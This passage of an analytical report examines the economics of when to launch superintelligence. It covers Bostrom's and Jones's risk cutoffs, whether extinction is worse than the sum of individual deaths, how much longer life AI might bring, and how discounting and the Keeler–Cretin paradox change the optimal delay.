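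The death rate without superintelligence matters much more to the timing results than to the launch rule. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would fall only from 97% to 86%. But with a starting risk of 50% that falls 10% a year, the optimal delay would rise from 9.4 years to about 24, and the risk at launch would fall to under 4% (own calculation). Bostrom agrees that an anti-aging breakthrough could push the best date back considerably. One commenter objected, fairly, that he models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is.

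In later versions, Bostrom lets the pace of safety research vary. He expects it to speed up once human-level AI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system, and to slow down after they have fixed the easier problems. The best plan is then often to reach human-level AI quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Discounting and diminishing marginal utility of life-years usually lengthen the waits in his models, while a better quality of life and extra weight for the worst-off usually shorten them.

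### Is extinction the sum of individual deaths?

Bostrom writes in a footnote that x can be either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. The launch rule gives the same answer either way. A forum commenter used this to construct a second bargain. Suppose that superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Of 8 billion people, 240 million would survive and have 336 billion years of life between them. Without superintelligence, the 8 billion would have 320 billion years. The bargain is therefore worth taking under the launch rule, although almost everyone would find it monstrous.

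The commenter then argues that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors, whereas the survivors of the second bargain could have children and carry on whatever people value in human life. On this argument, anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer the second bargain, and should also reject the first if the second is unacceptable.

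Bostrom replied that he had not meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that AI would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and it leaves out how the years are distributed and their diminishing value. He added that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the consequences are equal. Some people also care about equality of outcomes, and a lottery over who lives would make outcomes unequal.

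The commenter answered that the more elaborate models also allow large risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the chance of extinction is still 32% at the best date in Bostrom's basic timing model.

Bostrom's point about killing explains some of the horror at the second bargain, but it does little to show that the first is better, because people who launched a system they expected to kill everyone could hardly claim that they had merely allowed technology to advance. Equality is a better reason to prefer the first bargain, since everyone would share the same fate and nobody would outlive their family. But choosing it for that reason means giving up the certain survival of 240 million people for a 3% chance that nobody dies. Someone who thinks that is a bad trade thinks extinction involves a loss beyond the individual deaths, which Bostrom's rule does not include.

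Jones's planner also treats a chance of extinction as equivalent to the same share of the population dying, and Jones acknowledged that many people would reject this. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, his slides on Jones's 2025 paper, the economist Danial Lashkari asked whether human extinction equals the death of all individuals, under a heading that contrasts individual and societal objectives. The VSL can't answer this question, because it measures what workers and survey respondents would pay to lower their own risk of death in a world that would continue after their deaths.

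Some evidence suggests that people don't see an extra loss from extinction. Another forum commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when "asked in the most straightforward and unqualified way". These answers were first reactions, and people might answer differently after thinking about what extinction would prevent.

Lashkari also asked about catastrophes that don't end in death, such as an extreme concentration of power. Bostrom's rule gives failure a value of zero. If failure instead meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after success would be good, the cutoff would fall from 97% to 49% (own calculation). However, Bostrom notes that x is the probability of extinction, not of building a misaligned system (one whose goals conflict with human interests). Some misaligned systems might leave people alive, so the tolerable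 chance of building one could be higher than the cutoff.

### The dispute over counting only existing people

Bostrom's earlier work helped make the survival of future generations a central concern in the study of existential risk. In a 2003 paper, he argued that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. His new analysis counts only existing people, a restriction that the mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. Bostrom states the restriction openly and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström regards this as avoiding responsibility, since Bostrom chose to publish the case for speed first and leave the analysis that includes future people for later.

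Häggström also objects that the model counts people's wellbeing and ignores most of what they want. He cares about future generations, but the calculation leaves out that preference even though he is alive now. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey to support this guess about public opinion.

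His third complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

In his published replies, Bostrom answers forum commenters who made points similar to Häggström's, but not Häggström. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He suggested that it might be one part of a better view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" of competing theories, and he thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He had already written several papers on the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about all possible future people.

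This is a good defence of writing the paper but a weaker defence of its conclusion. There, Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate analogy for superintelligence without adding that the analogy holds only if future people don't count. When a commenter predicted that others would quote the paper as a general argument for speed, Bostrom called that plausible.

On consent, he replied that a patient makes the final decision about an operation, and that someone can analyse the risks without deciding who should choose. That is true, but much of the appeal of the comparison with surgery comes from the patient having agreed to the risk. A few companies or governments could launch superintelligence on behalf of billions of people who had not agreed to it.

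Bostrom also has a partial answer on preferences. People who care about their children may want to wait for a safer launch, while people who care about their elderly parents may want an earlier one, and he expects the two to roughly cancel. No opposing preference offsets a wish for humanity to survive. He accepts that people have this wish, but leaves it to an impersonal analysis he has not yet written. It arguably belongs in his current person-affecting analysis, which could count everything that existing people care about, including what happens after their deaths.

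The effect of counting future people depends on what AI would do for them. Suppose that without AI, humanity would last another 100 generations, each as large as today's population, with people living for 80 years. That adds 8,000 years of life for every person alive now. If AI put all the later generations at risk but lengthened only the lives of people alive today, the cutoff for launching now rather than never would be 1 − 8,040 ÷ 9,400, or 14.5%. With 1,000 generations it would be 1.7%. But if AI lengthened the later lives in the same proportion as today's, the cutoff would return to 97% (own calculation).

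Future people have a clearer interest in the launch date. Those born long after the launch lose nothing if it comes a few decades later, but they never exist if it goes wrong. A forum commenter reran the timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Expected remaining life fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6% (both risk figures were calculated for this report). The launch moved back by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's table, and launching at once was no longer best in any of them.

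## How much longer life the models assume AI will bring

Jones's and Bostrom's cutoffs depend more on how many years of life AI would add than on the value of each year. Neither took the number of added years from medical evidence, and their assumptions range from 20 years to more than a thousand.

### What the models assume

Jones gives only brief reasons for assuming that AI would halve mortality and so double life expectancy, from 100 years to 200. He points out that AI already helps with protein folding, drug discovery and reading images, and he thinks an AI that could raise growth to 10% a year would surely produce cures as well. This is a reason to expect mortality to fall, but not to expect it to fall by half rather than a tenth.

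In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom derives his figure of 1,400 years from the yearly risk of death for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is between 0.05% and 0.08%. He supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk at about 0.07% permanently, which gives an average of a little over 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). The ends of the range give 2,000 and 1,250 years. Most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents, so 1,400 years is roughly how long people would live if disease and ageing almost never killed them. Bostrom calls the figure conservative because superintelligence might prevent many of the accidents too. He was still using a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years in November 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026).

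To live that long, an 80-year-old would need the death risk of a 20-year-old, which means reversing sixty years of damage as well as stopping further ageing. Bostrom describes what that might involve, such as regrowing lost neurons and clearing clogged arteries, but the life tables only show how long people would live if it worked. His more modest case, a gain of 20 years, assumes that superintelligence does not change the ageing process.

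Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He argued that this would continue a trend, since life expectancy nearly doubled during the 20th century.

That precedent is weaker than it looks. Much of the 20th-century gain came from saving infants and children, and preventing a death in childhood adds decades of life. Life expectancy at older ages has risen much more slowly. In 1940, American men aged 65 could expect another 11.9 years and women another 13.4, according to the Social Security Administration's *Period Life Expectancy* (2024). By 2024 the figure for both sexes together was 19.87, according to *Life Expectancy in the United States Returns to PrePandemic Levels*, a gain of about seven years in more than eight decades. Few people in rich countries now die young,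 so most future gains have to come from old people living longer.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil is bolder than any of the modellers. In *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, Gefen (2026) reports Kurzweil's prediction that AI and molecular biology could soon bring "longevity escape velocity", the point at which science adds at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes. Gefen adds that scientists are far from convinced.

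### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes the project. Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, the institute asked the panel to forecast US life expectancy under different assumptions about how far AI will have advanced by 2030. The median expert expected life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress, compared with 79 now. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports these results but not the number of respondents.

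The question was about period life expectancy, which is how long people would live on average if they faced a single year's death rates at every age. A forecast of 95 for 2100 therefore describes death rates in that year, not the average lifespan of people alive today.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a rapid scenario in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, and a slow scenario in which it is only a capable assistant. Under the rapid scenario, AI would be as good as the best medical researchers by 2030. Even with seventy years of such research, the median expert still expected people to live only 16 years longer than they do today.

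The results of Jones's model depend on the ratio of life expectancy with AI to life expectancy without it. The table applies each ratio to his starting point of 100 years, with γ = 2 and 10% growth. All results except the 29.0% were calculated for this report.

| Source | Years without AI | Years with AI | Ratio | Cutoff in Jones's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | – | – | 1 | 4.9% |
| LEAP's median expert, slow and rapid AI | 85 | 95 | 1.12 | 10.0% |
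| Bostrom's 20-year gain | 40 remaining | 60 remaining | 1.5 | 21.0% |
| Jones | 100 | 200 | 2 | 29.0% |
| Amodei | 75 | 150 | 2 | 29.0% |
| Bostrom's main case | 40 remaining | 1,400 remaining | 35 | 51.6% |

For the LEAP row, multiplying 100 years by 95 ÷ 85 gives about 112, which means a mortality hazard of 0.895%. Welfare with AI is then 7 ÷ 0.01895 − 1 ÷ 0.11895 = 361.0, and the cutoff is 1 − 325 ÷ 361.0, or 10.0%. Under the experts' forecast, Jones's planner would therefore accept about a third of the risk that it would accept for a doubled lifespan.

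Even the 10% cutoff is high, because the model assumes the whole gain arrives on the day society adopts AI. If the gain arrived all at once in 2100, the cutoff would be 6.1%, barely higher than for growth alone. If it arrived gradually, the cutoff would be between 6.1% and 10% (own calculation).

The effect on Bostrom's launch rule is larger. Adding the panel's 6 and 16 years to his 40 would give people 46 years left with slow AI progress and 56 with rapid progress. The cutoff would then be 1 − 46 ÷ 56, or 18%, instead of 97% (own calculation). This estimate is also generous, since most people alive today will be dead before 2100.

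Risks of this size are no longer well above what experts fear. In LEAP's previous survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Extinction is a much narrower event, so these figures can't be compared directly with a cutoff. But a planner who expects AI to add ten years of life has far less room for error than one who expects it to add a hundred.

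A defender of the larger numbers could reply that the cutoffs depend on the average over all outcomes, not the median, and that a small chance of a very large gain can make up most of an average. Suppose a successful launch has a 90% chance of bringing the experts' ten-year gain and a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years. Average remaining life after a successful launch is then 0.9 × 56 + 0.1 × 1,400, or about 190 years, and Bostrom's cutoff rises from 18% to 76%. In Jones's model, where later years count for less, the same 10% chance raises the cutoff only from 10% to about 17% (own calculation).

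This reply is correct but limited. The institute's summary gives a one-in-ten figure for economic growth but only medians for life expectancy, so the survey neither supports nor rules out a 10% chance of radical life extension. It does show that 1,400 years, when used as the expected result of success, is far from what the typical expert expects.

Forecasters have also been wrong about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of events and found that superforecasters and the public were much too cautious, experts were too cautious by a smaller margin, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. These errors matter less here because the LEAP question told people to assume rapid progress. They had to judge how quickly that progress would lengthen lives, and nobody has a track record of forecasting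 that.

### Curing diseases and slowing ageing

Even a great deal of medical progress may add only modestly to life expectancy, because the yearly risk of death rises exponentially with age, doubling roughly every eight years of adult life in rich countries. In an essay on what people might buy in an economy with advanced AI, Coey (2026) notes that a 70-year-old American can expect to live about 15 more years, but could expect about 50 if the risk of death stayed where it was at 70.

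Curing one disease doesn't stop the risk of death from rising with age. Someone cured of cancer at 75 can still die of heart disease, a stroke or dementia, and the combined risk of dying from these will double over the next eight years. Demographers call them competing causes of death.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate if a cure removes the same share of deaths at every age. Everyone then faces the risk that somewhat younger people face now. Removing half of all deaths gives an 80-year-old the present risk of a 72-year-old, and so adds about eight years. In general,

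years gained ≈ 8 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − share of deaths removed)).

Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths, so curing all of it would add about 2.6 years of life. The table compares cures of different sizes with changes in ageing itself. It assumes a yearly death risk of 2% at age 70, which matches Coey's 50 years (own calculation).

| Change | Years added |
|---|---|
| Cure a disease that causes 1% of deaths | 0.1 (six weeks) |
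| Cure a fifth of deaths | 2.6 |
| Cure two-fifths of deaths | 5.9 |
| Cure half of deaths | 8 |
| Cure three-quarters of deaths | 16 |
| Halve the speed of ageing from age 30 | 35 |
| Stop ageing at 30 | about 1,550 |

These figures are rough because the share of deaths from each disease varies with age, but the differences are so large that better data would not change the conclusion. To raise life expectancy from 79 to 158, cures alone would have to halve the death rate at every age about ten times, to roughly a thousandth of today's level. Halving the speed of ageing would by itself provide nearly half of that 79-year gain.

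The median expert's forecast of 95 years corresponds to cutting deaths at every age by three-quarters. It looks cautious beside Bostrom's, but it still assumes that medicine will improve dramatically over a century, though not that people will stop aging.

Curing cancer and heart disease might plausibly halve the mortality rate, but that would double life expectancy, as Jones assumes, only if the risk of death were the same at every age. Because real death rates rise with age, halving them at every age would add only eight years to American life expectancy, raising it from 79 to 87. An equal proportional gain in Jones's model would lower the cutoff from 29% to about 9% (own calculation). The 29% cutoff therefore requires AI to slow ageing drastically, not just to cure half of all fatal disease.

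So far, AI-designed drugs have given more support to hopes of treating particular diseases than to hopes of much longer lives. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Insilico Medicine tested rentosertib, a drug it had developed with AI, on 71 people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and measured breathing, not survival. Even complete cures for diseases like this one would each add only weeks or months to average life expectancy.

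Evidence that anyone can slow human ageing is much weaker. Coey points out that very slow ageing is at least biologically possible in a mammal, because the death rate of naked mole-rats seems to rise little or not at all with age. The US National Institute on Aging has also found several treatments that lengthen the lives of mice. The best so far is the drug rapamycin, which Coey says lengthens them by about 10%. No one has shown that it does the same for people, but if it did, it would add around eight years, as much as preventing half of all deaths.

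Coey thinks AI may suit the problem because ageing is messy, with many interacting causes and no simple law, and AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, succeeded on another messy problem. He concedes that ageing is probably messier, and harder to turn into a task for training a model. Researchers could check AlphaFold's predictions against known protein structures, but they would have to wait decades to learn whether a treatment lengthens human lives, unless they find earlier signs that reliably predict it.

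He also expects success to be expensive. Americans already spend about 18% of GDP on health care, and a society that could buy extra decades might spend far more. Jones's model leaves out the cost of longer life, but the omission is minor. If people had to give up half of their consumption forever to pay for the doubled lifespan, the cutoff would fall only from 29.0% to 27.7% (own calculation). The change is small because, with γ = 2, money matters so little after years of 10% growth that longer life is worth almost any price.

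### What medicine would achieve anyway

AI should get credit only for the years it adds beyond what people would have gained without it. If life expectancy would reach 85 by 2100 anyway, and 95 with rapid AI progress, AI adds ten years. Counting from today's 79 instead would give 16 years and raise the cutoff in Jones's model from 10% to 13% (own calculation). However, the ten-year difference compares rapid progress with slow progress, and life expectancy might not reach 85 with no further AI.

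It might do a good deal worse. US life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, but the recent record is poor. Future Timeline's *U.S. life expectancy predicted to stall by 2050* (2024) describes a study in *The Lancet* that projects only modest increases by mid-century. In *Insights into US life expectancy stagnation from birth cohort mortality dynamics*, Abrams, Bramajo and colleagues (2026) find that health improved from one generation to the next until the people born in the 1950s and has worsened in later generations. They warn of long stagnation or even a sustained decline.

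Other rich countries are doing better than the United States, but their gains in life expectancy are slowing too. Héctor Pifarré i Arolas, José Andrade and Carlo Giovanni Camarda applied six forecasting models to 23 of these countries and concluded that no generation born after 1939 will live to 100 on average, according to SciTechDaily.

None of this establishes a biological limit. The models project past trends, which AI might break. In *How Might the Use of AI to Improve Life Expectancy Impact Traditional Actuarial Methods*, the actuary Emily Dave (2025) warns that her profession's methods may not work well when something as disruptive as AI could change death rates. The studies are better evidence about the baseline without AI. They suggest that medicine on its present course will add a few years to life expectancy this century, so it is reasonable for Jones to hold mortality constant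 in that baseline.

Bostrom instead compares launching superintelligence with a world that still has ordinary medical research and all AI short of superintelligence, which might find ways to slow ageing on their own. He writes that if people became confident that a treatment would reduce the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, they might sensibly wait 50 years for a safer launch. He calculates that the risk of dying during that wait would be no greater than during ten years at today's death rates.

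Bostrom never estimates how likely people are to gain long life by a route other than superintelligence. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to this and concluded that Bostrom's recommendations to launch quickly assume the chance is near zero.

The omission matters even in Bostrom's simplest model. Let p be the chance that a person alive today would get the same 1,400 years without superintelligence. Never launching is then worth (1 − p) × 40 + p × 1,400 years, and the cutoff becomes

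(1 − p) × 97.1%.

Each ten-point increase in p, the probability that ordinary longevity research succeeds, therefore lowers the acceptable risk by nearly ten points. At p = 20% the cutoff is 78%, and at p = 50% it is 49% (own calculation). Kurzweil's optimism is thus a reason against haste, because if longevity escape velocity is only a few years away and doesn't require superintelligence, most people have little to gain from a dangerous launch.

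Bostrom gives reasons to think that p is small. New treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people, so he doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce death rates quickly. Such systems might instead raise death rates by helping people make biological weapons or by provoking a war. In his reply to critics, he adds that technical progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far. He accepts that AI might speed up this progress before superintelligence arrives, and sees this as a reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

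The LEAP forecasts partly support him, since the median expert expects only six more years of life by 2100 if AI progress is slow. But the same experts expect only 16 more if AI soon matches the best humans, which is hard to reconcile with 1,400 years after a launch. Someone who expects superintelligence to abolish ageing needs to explain why slightly weaker systems, working for decades with human researchers, would barely slow ageing. The reason may be that the problem is so hard that only a far greater intelligence could solve it. But that difficulty would also make it less certain that superintelligence would solve it in time for people alive today.

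## Discounting later life-years and the Keeler–Cretin paradox

Bostrom's launch rule gives a year of life in the 33rd century the same weight as one next year, but even a modest discount rate removes most of the value of a 1,400-year life.

In the model, a discount rate works like extra mortality. A year of life that lies t years ahead counts for less because the person may be dead by then (e⁻ᵐᵗ) and for less again because it comes late (e⁻ᵖᵗ, where p stands for the discount rate ρ). Remaining life is then worth 1/(ρ + m) years instead of 1/m, and launching at once beats never launching if

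x < 1 − (ρ + m₁) ÷ (ρ + m₀).

At a 3% discount rate, the 40 years that people have left without superintelligence count as 1 ÷ 0.055, or 18.2 years. The 1,400 years after a successful launch count as 1 ÷ 0.0307, or 32.6 years. A successful launch therefore gives people 1.8 times the years they already have, down from 35 times without discounting, and the cutoff falls from 97% to 44%. The table shows other rates and the case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years (own calculation).

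| Discount rate | 40 years count as | 1,400 years count as | Cutoff, 1,400 years | Cutoff, 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0 | 1,400 | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 1.5% | 25.0 | 63.6 | 60.7% | 20.8% |
| 3% | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44.2% | 15.2% |
| 5% | 13.3 | 19.7 | 32.4% | 11.1% |

Discounting also makes the exact length of very long lives unimportant. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 200 years gives a cutoff of 36%, and immortality gives 45%, barely more than 1,400 years does. Smaller gains in life expectancy still matter. The expert panel's forecast gives a cutoff of 18% without discounting and 7.5% at 3% (own calculation).

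The 44% cutoff is probably too high even at that rate. With a constant mortality hazard, some people die next year and others live another century, and discounting reduces the value of the long lives most. If everyone had exactly 40 years left, those years would count as 23.3 discounted years instead of 18.2, and the cutoff would be 28%. A real population, with people of all ages, falls between these two cases (own calculation).

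### How discounting changes the launch date

In the timing model, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + ρ + r), where r is again the speed of safety progress. A higher ρ lowers this threshold and so lengthens the wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following delays for a starting risk of 50%:

| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
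|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | never | never |
| 0.1% | now | now | 142 years | 448 years |
| 1% | now | 3.0 years | 29 years | 56 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

When safety improves quickly, the question is settled within a few years, too soon for a 3% discount rate to matter much. When safety improves slowly, the threshold lies close to the now-or-never cutoff, which has dropped from 97% to 44%, so a 50% risk that used to be well below the cutoff is now above it. The changes are smaller for lower starting risks. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If it starts at 1%, hardly anything changes.

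The longest delays are less precise than they look. After 142 years, 97% of the people Bostrom counts would be dead. Launching then would add less than an hour of discounted life per person compared with never launching (own calculation), so the model gives the two options nearly the same value.

All this assumes that a year of life after the launch is as good as one before it. If life after the launch were much better, impatient people would want it sooner, and discounting would favor an earlier launch.

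Bostrom's ρ is a pure time preference, the degree to which people care less about a year simply because it comes later. It excludes the risk of dying before that year, which the mortality hazard already covers. Most official discount rates rest on other grounds, such as rising incomes and the return on investment. Health economists have long disputed whether those grounds apply to years of life.

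### Why delay can seem to improve every programme

The best-known argument for discounting health comes from *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (Keeler and Cretin, 1983). The paper shows that if analysts discount a programme's costs but not its benefits, delaying the programme always improves it, as long as the ability to produce the benefits does not fall too quickly over time.

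Suppose a health programme costs $1 million and adds 100 years of life, so each life-year costs $10,000. If the government postpones the programme for 50 years and its money earns 3% a year, it needs to set aside only $1 million ÷ 1.03⁵⁰, or about $228,000, today. If the life-years are not discounted, they still count as 100, so each now costs about $2,280. A delay of 100 years lowers the cost to about $520. Because every further delay lowers the cost per life-year, a government that tries to minimise that cost never starts the programme.

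Discounting the life-years at 3% as well removes the effect. After a 50-year delay, they count as 22.8 life-years, and the cost per life-year is again $228,000 ÷ 22.8 = $10,000. Keeler and Cretin therefore argued for using the same rate for money and health. In their setup, using a lower rate for health does not remove the problem. At 1%, the postponed programme delivers 60.8 discounted life-years at about $3,750 each, so waiting still looks much better than starting now.

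### Replies to the paradox

One reply is that the value of health changes over time. Gravelle and Smith (2001) argue in *Discounting for health effects in cost–benefit and cost‐effectiveness analysis* that analysts who put a money value on health should discount it at the same rate as costs, while those who count QALYs can validly use a lower rate if the value of health is rising. Suppose a life-year is worth $250,000 today and its value grows by 2% a year. A life-year 50 years from now will be worth $673,000, which at a 3% discount rate is $153,000 today, or 61% of the value of a life-year now. Discounting the life-year itself at about 1% gives the same answer, so the lower rate is a shortcut for valuing health in money and discounting it at the same rate as costs.

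The mistake in the paradox is to compare dates by cost per life-year, when the government should choose the date with the largest net benefit. Zuber and Fleurbaey (2020) make this point in *To Discount or Not to Discount?* by converting life-years into money before comparing dates. In the example, 100 life-years at $250,000 each are worth $25 million, so starting now brings a net benefit of $24 million. Waiting 50 years cuts the cost per life-year by more than 60%, but it brings $67.3 million of benefits for $1 million, a net benefit worth only $15.1 million today (own calculation).

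Some delay can still be right. With the same growth and discount rates, a programme that just breaks even today is best postponed for about 56 years, while one worth more than about three times its cost should start at once (own calculation). But delaying a programme forever is never best, because the value of its benefits grows at less than the discount rate.

Zuber and Fleurbaey concede that endless postponement follows if the discount rate for health is zero or negative. They don't find this paradoxical, since later health benefits are then worth at least as much as earlier ones. They also doubt that postponement could continue indefinitely, because as governments put off more programmes, people alive now would become worse off compared with later generations and their needs would become more urgent. That would raise the discount rate until delay was no longer worthwhile. This defence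 works only if analysts let the rate respond to such changes, and Zuber and Fleurbaey call the paradox a serious drawback of a rigid zero rate.

In *Discounting future health*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects the paradox's set-up. She points out that it requires a treatment that is good value today but that patients in 50 years will not get unless someone saves for it now. A positive discount rate for money normally means that people will be richer later. A richer health service would pay more for each QALY, so it would already be funding a treatment that is good value by today's standards. The money set aside today would therefore go to a less effective treatment that the later health service had turned down. The paradox assumes that $4.4 million in 50 years buys 4.4 times as many life-years as $1 million buys now, but on Greaves's account it would buy fewer than that.

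She adds that there is no single discount rate for money in any deep sense. If rice is scarce today but will be plentiful in ten years, while beans will be only slightly more plentiful than they are now, rice needs a higher discount rate than beans. The rate for money is an average over such goods, and the rate for health need not match it.

According to *Budget allocation and the revealed social rate of time preference for health*, when a health service has a fixed budget, the right discount rate for health depends on how fast the service's price limit for a QALY grows and on the interest rate at which the government can save or borrow, not on how fast the money value of health grows. Claxton, Asaria and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for Timing when Assessing Health-Related Policies*, recommend converting all of a project's effects into a common unit before discounting, so that the discount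 rate doesn't have to reflect several considerations at once.

The replies refute the claim that health and money must be discounted at the same rate. They make a weaker case for a rate of exactly zero, which is the rate that produces Bostrom's 97%.

### Which rate to use for years of life

Official practice mostly follows Keeler and Cretin. Gravelle (2007) reported that most government and regulatory bodies discounted costs and health at the same rate, usually between 3% and 5%. According to Greaves, NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, raised its rate for health from 1.5% to 3.5% in 2004. OHE's *Looking Further Afield* explains that NICE takes the 3.5% from the UK Treasury and applies it to both costs and health effects. The US health department uses 3% and 7% for both. By contrast, the Global Burden of Disease study, which measures the health lost to illness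 and early death worldwide, discounted future health at 3% in its early editions but dropped discounting in its 2010 edition, on the ground that a healthy year matters equally whenever someone lives it.

The cutoff in Bostrom's rule varies widely across these rates. It is 97% at the Global Burden of Disease study's rate, 61% at NICE's old rate, 40% at its present one, and 44% or 26% at the two American rates (own calculation).

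The official rates near 3% are hard to justify for discounting later life-years. The least disputed reason for discounting money is that an extra dollar does less good for people who are already rich. Greaves notes that this reason doesn't apply to QALYs, because researchers construct the QALY scale so that each unit adds about the same amount to wellbeing. She also rejects pure time preference, at least for public decisions about health. Some people defend it as justified partiality towards the present, but she replies that partiality would mean favouring people alive today, not favouring their health this year over their health in 40 years. Bostrom counts only people alive today, so her reply applies directly to his model.

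Greaves does accept two reasons for discounting health. Earlier health improvements let people work and invest sooner, and later benefits are less certain to arrive. The economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change, for example, allowed for a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would go extinct from causes unrelated to climate change. With a discount rate of 0.1% a year, Bostrom's cutoff is 93%.

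Zuber and Fleurbaey give a different argument for a low positive discount rate. They suppose that an extra year matters less to someone whose life is going better. With a moderate aversion to inequality, the discount rate for health equals the growth rate of lifespans. Life expectancy worldwide rose from 34 years in 1913 to 70 in 2012, or about 0.7% a year, and they expect slower growth in future. They suggest testing a rate of about 1%, at which Bostrom's cutoff is 69% (own calculation).

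Their estimate explicitly excludes a revolution in the treatment of ageing, but Bostrom assumes one. If average lifespans rose from 70 years to 1,400 over a century, their formula would give a discount rate of 3% a year for that century (own calculation). The choice of discount rate therefore depends partly on how much an extra year is worth to someone who already has hundreds.

The method of discounting matters as well as the rate. Analysts normally discount each lost year according to when the person would have lived it. Greaves argues that if uncertainty is the reason for discounting, they should mostly use the date of death instead. Suppose AI prevents a death 40 years from now, adding 1,360 years of life. The usual method discounts the last of those years by 1,400 years, while Greaves's discounts all of them by 40. Even at a 3% discount rate, Bostrom's cutoff would then be about 91%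 (own calculation).

### Could it be best to postpone AI forever?

Neither Bostrom nor Jones cites Keeler and Cretin, and no paper on AI risk discussed here applies their paradox to the timing of AI, so the application below is this report's own. In their paradox, a planner who does not discount benefits delays endlessly. The closest discussion is a footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where endless delay arises because people often discount the next few moments far more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom compares such decision-makers to a swimmer who keeps balking at cold water. He expects competition between AI developers to prevent such delay unless a single actor or international body controls the timing.

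Delaying AI resembles delaying a health programme in the Keeler–Cretin paradox, because waiting reduces what must be given up for the same benefit. The government can set aside less money for the programme because the money earns interest, and people can accept less risk from AI because safety research reduces it. If the benefit were just as large whenever it came, waiting a little longer would always be better.

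A later launch produces a smaller benefit for people alive now, because about 2.5% of them die each year and miss it altogether. Keeler and Cretin's condition rules out this decline in the ability to produce the benefit. The decline is why Bostrom's model can recommend a launch date without any discounting.

A planner who counts future generations loses this protection, because new people replace those who die. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year indefinitely, a failed launch ends humanity, and a successful one doubles the value of every later year. How long to wait then depends on how long humanity would otherwise last (own calculation, except for the first row):

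| Whom the planner counts | Best delay |
|---|---|
| People alive now (Bostrom's model) | 9.4 years |
| All generations, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 44 years |
| All generations for 10,000 years | 66 years |
| All generations for a million years | 110 years |
| All generations forever | no best date |

Each tenfold increase in humanity's future adds about 22 years to the wait before launch. The full paradox, in which the planner never launches, returns only if the future is endless and undiscounted and safety research keeps reducing the risk forever. If research stalled with the risk at 1%, this planner would launch then. A small yearly risk of extinction from other causes would also lead the planner to set a launch date, because it works like a discount rate.

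Zuber and Fleurbaey's point about priority also applies to a 110-year delay, which would leave some people to die at ordinary ages so that later generations could live much longer. A planner who gave extra weight to the worst-off would choose a shorter delay.

A second paradox concerns eradicating a disease. Without discounting, eradication has an infinite expected benefit even if it might fail, because success would prevent illness forever, so the whole health budget should go to it. The same argument applied to human extinction implies that every spare dollar should go to AI safety. Zuber and Fleurbaey answer that the last dollar spent on eradication only brings success slightly closer, so governments should weigh it against the patients it could treat today. That answer is weaker for extinction, because a health service can resume an eradication campaign that runs short of money, but nobody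 would be left to resume safety work after the launch of an AI that kills everyone.

### Why Jones's cutoff can rise to 91%

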